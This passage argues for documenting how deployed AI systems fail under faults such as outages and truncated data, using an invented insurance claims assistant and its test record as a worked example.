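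It is harder to say whether outages are becoming more common. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) reports that Ookla counted six disruption days across ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. A disruption day is one on which a service received more than ten times its own median number of daily reports over the 471-day period. Claude accounts for 39 of the 51, leaving 12 for the other three services. It received almost no reports in early 2025, which pulled its median down, and its typical daily number then rose from 285 in July 2025 to 2,830 in March 2026. By then, an ordinary day may have come close to the threshold simply because Claude had more users.

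The causes of failure often lie outside the model. InfoCom mentions two incidents at OpenAI that began with routine changes, one an operating-system update on the company's servers in June 2025 and the other a configuration change in February 2026. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that infrastructure was the main cause of incidents in Microsoft's services based on language models. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorted 156 serious incidents into failures of infrastructure, model configuration, operations and the software that runs the model. None of these categories covers flaws in what a model has learned, so testing the model alone would not reveal these failures.

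Downtime adds up across a system's dependencies. Suppose the claims assistant relies on five services that fail independently, each available 99.5% of the time. All five are available at once 97.5% of the time (0.995^5). At least one is down for the remaining 2.5%, about 53 hours in 90 days.

Incidents continued through the autumn. IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026), a page on a small tracking site that quotes Anthropic's notices, lists 78 minutes of errors across several models and the API. The same site's *ChatGPT problems on 25 November 2026* (2026) lists almost four and a half hours of trouble with ChatGPT.

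Availability figures do not cover malformed or unfamiliar inputs. They generally count failed requests, so they miss a price in the wrong unit. How often such inputs arrive depends on the system's suppliers and users, and the insurer can learn this only from its own records. A service open to the public will almost certainly receive both kinds, because suppliers change their formats and customers photograph whatever happens to their cars. A closed system that reads one fixed format from one machine might rarely receive either, so its reviewers could justify a shorter test.

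### What deployers can plan for

Some protections require no knowledge of how a system fails. The insurer can make a handler approve every payment, cap the size of offers or switch the assistant off, so the third step of the argument is too strong. But blanket measures are expensive, since handlers have to check every offer to find the wrong ones. If the insurer knows that silent failures happen mostly when policy records are truncated, it can have handlers check only the claims with incomplete records.

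Supervision designed for one kind of failure may do little about another. The monitor in RetryRealistic reduced fabrication overall but helped little with truncated data. An insurer that saw only the overall figures might buy such a monitor and consider the problem solved. Results for each type of fault would show the insurer that it also needs a row count to catch truncated data.

How much detail a deployer needs depends on how much the system does alone. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful to a person who reviews its work, but unacceptable if it acts without review. Review helps only if the reviewer can recognise the failures. For example, a handler who approves offers without seeing the full policy record will approve most of the wrong offers too.

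Missing information about suppliers can also undermine a fallback. ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all had outages on the morning of 3 September 2026. Anthropic's errors lasted from 6:23 to 9:16 a.m. Pacific time. OpenAI, which blamed a routing error, had problems from about 7:43 to 9:15. If two providers are each unavailable 0.5% of the time and fail independently, both should be down together for about three minutes in 90 days. OpenAI's and Anthropic's problems overlapped for about an hour and a half, although many requests may have succeeded, since both companies reported higher error rates rather than a complete stop.

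Nobody has established a common cause. SpaceX said that a failure at its Memphis data centre had affected xAI's Grok and its "compute partners", and Anthropic rents capacity from SpaceX. Some users suggested that people locked out of Claude and Grok then overloaded ChatGPT. An insurer that uses Claude as its main model and an OpenAI model as its backup would want to know which explanation is right, because the remedies differ. Adding a third provider with its own data centre would help if the problem was a shared data centre, but that provider might also be overloaded if the problem was a rush of displaced users. Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research company Forrester, told ITPro that without a clear cause, customers cannot assess how likely such an event is to happen again.

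Luke Kehoe, Ookla's lead analyst, says in Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026) that companies building on an AI service take on the risks of both that service and the cloud company it runs on. A record that names only the AI provider therefore leaves out part of what can fail.

### Who can find out most cheaply

A tester can disconnect the payment service, send the claims assistant 60 truncated policy records in an afternoon, and compare each offer with the correct one. A customer who gets a wrong offer sees only one case and doesn't know that the database returned only part of the record. If 12 wrong offers reached customers and each caused a $600 loss, the insurer and its customers would lose $7,200 in total before anyone could notice the pattern. If 50 insurers bought the same assistant, one test by its developer could replace separate tests by all 50.

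However, the developer cannot test everything, because it doesn't have the insurer's policy database and doesn't know how many handlers are on duty. The company that trains the language model can best find out how the model treats a truncated reply, while the insurer can best find out whether its staff can cope with a day of handovers.

A developer may not run even an inexpensive test, because it pays for the test and may lose sales if the results are bad, while customers bear part of the harm if nobody runs it. This gives reviewers a reason to require the results instead of waiting for the developer to offer them.

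### Objections

Nobody can list every fault, let alone test it, so a record can support a claim about the faults it covers, but never the claim that a system is trustworthy without qualification. That doesn't justify testing nothing, just as the endless variety of photographs doesn't justify skipping accuracy tests. There are also fewer faults to test than there are causes, because different causes can produce the same error. The assistant's code may receive the same timeout from a fire, an expired certificate or a misconfigured server, so one test covers much of the response to each.

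Records also go out of date, sometimes within weeks. In August 2026, Anthropic's incident notices listed Mythos 5, Fable 5, Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5. By 23 November, they listed Mythos 5.2, Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Less than three months later, a test of any model on the first list would have described an older version. Mishra and colleagues add that a model can "age" without any update, because the data it receives drift away from its training data.

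A version number and a retest date partly solve this problem. If the supplier lets the insurer keep a fixed version, the record stays relevant as long as the insurer uses that version and its own data don't change much. If the supplier changes the model without notice, the old results can't support firm conclusions about the current system until someone repeats the test. They are still useful as a test plan, because a tester can rerun the same 60 claims and compare the results.

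A record could help attackers. A dishonest customer who reads that the classifier grades blurred photographs too generously can send blurred photographs. Knowing that the assistant mishandles truncated records is much less useful, because customers cannot normally truncate them. For faults that outsiders can cause, the insurer can share the details only with its supplier and its reviewer, and publish a summary. These faults should still be recorded, and the insurer should see the entries, because it has to build the protection.

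People could also fill in the record without learning anything from it. Rabanser and colleagues propose reliability scores themselves, but warn that developers can optimise for them without fixing the underlying failures, and that companies could use good scores to justify deploying a system too early. A developer could also choose a mild test, or one in which few of the injected faults reach the agent, as may have happened in the Princeton study.

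A reviewer can make this harder by asking how many faults reached the system, reading the logs of failed runs and repeating a sample with faults the developer did not choose. Uniform targets would make it easier, because a sensible target for one use may be wrong for another. Rabanser and colleagues point out that users want consistent output from an agent that writes code, but would find consistency a drawback in a brainstorming tool. A good review needs a careful record, but the record alone is not enough.

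Rabanser and colleagues argue in an appendix that better models would make such records redundant only at perfect accuracy, where a model is trivially consistent because it always succeeds. Below that level, one model may fail on the same identifiable tasks every time, so its users can route those tasks to a person, while another with the same accuracy fails on different tasks in each run.

Even perfect accuracy on a test without faults would show nothing about the code that handles a timeout. A better model cannot recover missing rows if the reply looks complete and there is nowhere else to check. In RetryRealistic, DeepSeek-V4 had the lowest fabrication rate overall, but it fabricated in 27.2% of its runs with truncated data.

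Progress changes which tests are worth running. The Princeton group found that recent leading models broke the rules of the airline tasks much less often than older ones, but wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation. An insurer with a limited budget should therefore probably spend less on testing whether a current model retries after a timeout, and more on testing whether payouts are correct when data are missing.

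### A record for the claims assistant

The claims assistant looks up a customer's past claims to check whether the insurer has already paid for the same damage. The following record describes a test in which some of those claims were missing. Every detail is invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Claims assistant 4.2, with language model version 2026-10-14, prompt revision 88 and damage classifier 12 |
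| Dependencies | Policy database 7.1, repair-price service 3.4, test copy of the payment service |
| Fault | The policy database returns half of the customer's past claims and reports success |
| Persistence | Every request about that customer until the claim ends |
| Runs | 60 different claims, one run each; the agent received a truncated record in all 60 |
| Results | 31 correct, 17 announced failures, 12 silent failures (20%, 95% Wilson interval 12–32%) |
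| Same claims with complete records | 57 correct, 2 announced failures, 1 silent failure |
| Detection | None in version 4.2. Version 4.3 will compare the number of past claims received with a separate count |
| Fallback | In version 4.3, a claims handler takes over if the two numbers differ |
| Owner | Head of claims operations |
| Retest | Before the release of 4.3, after a change to the model, prompt or policy database, after any related incident, and otherwise every 90 days |
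| Not tested | The new count, claims in German, more than 200 handovers in a day |

If a supplier summarised the same test as "The system is robust to outages", a reader would not learn that one offer in five was wrong and came with no warning, which version produced those offers, or whether anyone has fixed the problem. The supplier could defend the summary because the assistant did not crash in any of the 60 runs, but most people would not call incomplete records an outage.

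The run with complete records shows how many silent failures the fault added. There was 1 in that run and 12 on the same claims with the fault. Without that comparison, a critic could say that the assistant might have made all 12 mistakes anyway.

The Wilson interval gives the range of true failure rates that fit the result reasonably well. If testers repeated the whole test many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true rate. The formula is:

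(p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share of silent failures (12/60 = 0.2), n is the number of runs (60), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The result is 12% to 32%. A simpler formula, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n), gives a similar interval of 10% to 30%. But with no silent failures in 60 runs, the simpler formula gives 0% to 0%, which wrongly rules out silent failures, while Wilson's gives 0% to 6%. Both formulas assume independent runs, so the record states that the testers used 60 different claims.

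The insurer can combine these figures with its own. If one policy record in 1,000 arrives incomplete and the insurer handles 3,000 claims a day, three claims are affected, and 20% of three is 0.6 silent failures a day. At $600 each, they cost about $360 a day, or between $210 and $570 if the true failure rate lies within the interval. The range is wide, but if the extra count costs $30 a day and catches most of the incomplete records, it is clearly worth adding. The insurer could not make this calculation from a record that said only "robust to outages".

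The record needs an owner and a retest date because it lists a count that is only planned for version 4.3. If no named person is responsible for the count, the next release may go out without it, and the record will then describe a protection that doesn't exist.

### Stating what nobody tested

If a record does not mention German claims, a reader cannot tell whether the assistant passed a test on them, failed one that the supplier left out, or never had one. NIST's framework asks organisations to document risks they do not measure, but the reason for doing so is practical. An insurer that knows about a gap can run the test itself or keep those claims away from the assistant. A bare list is less useful than one with a reason and a temporary limit for each gap:

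| Not tested | Reason | Limit until somebody tests it |
|---|---|---|
| The new count of past claims | Version 4.3 is unfinished | Handlers approve all offers above $1,000 |
| Claims in German | Too few examples with known correct offers | Handlers take all German claims |
| More than 200 handovers in a day | Requires an exercise with staff | Customers receive no promised reply time during an outage |

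The limits discourage a supplier from abusing the list by declaring almost everything untested and leaving the insurer to bear the consequences. Each gap counts against the supplier, because a buyer can see how much of the work handlers must still do.

The testers can list only the gaps they have thought of, so they should also record how they looked for faults. For instance, they might record that they read a month of outgoing calls but did not ask the two price suppliers where they rent their servers. A reader who knows that the suppliers share a data centre can then see that the testers could have missed a joint outage.
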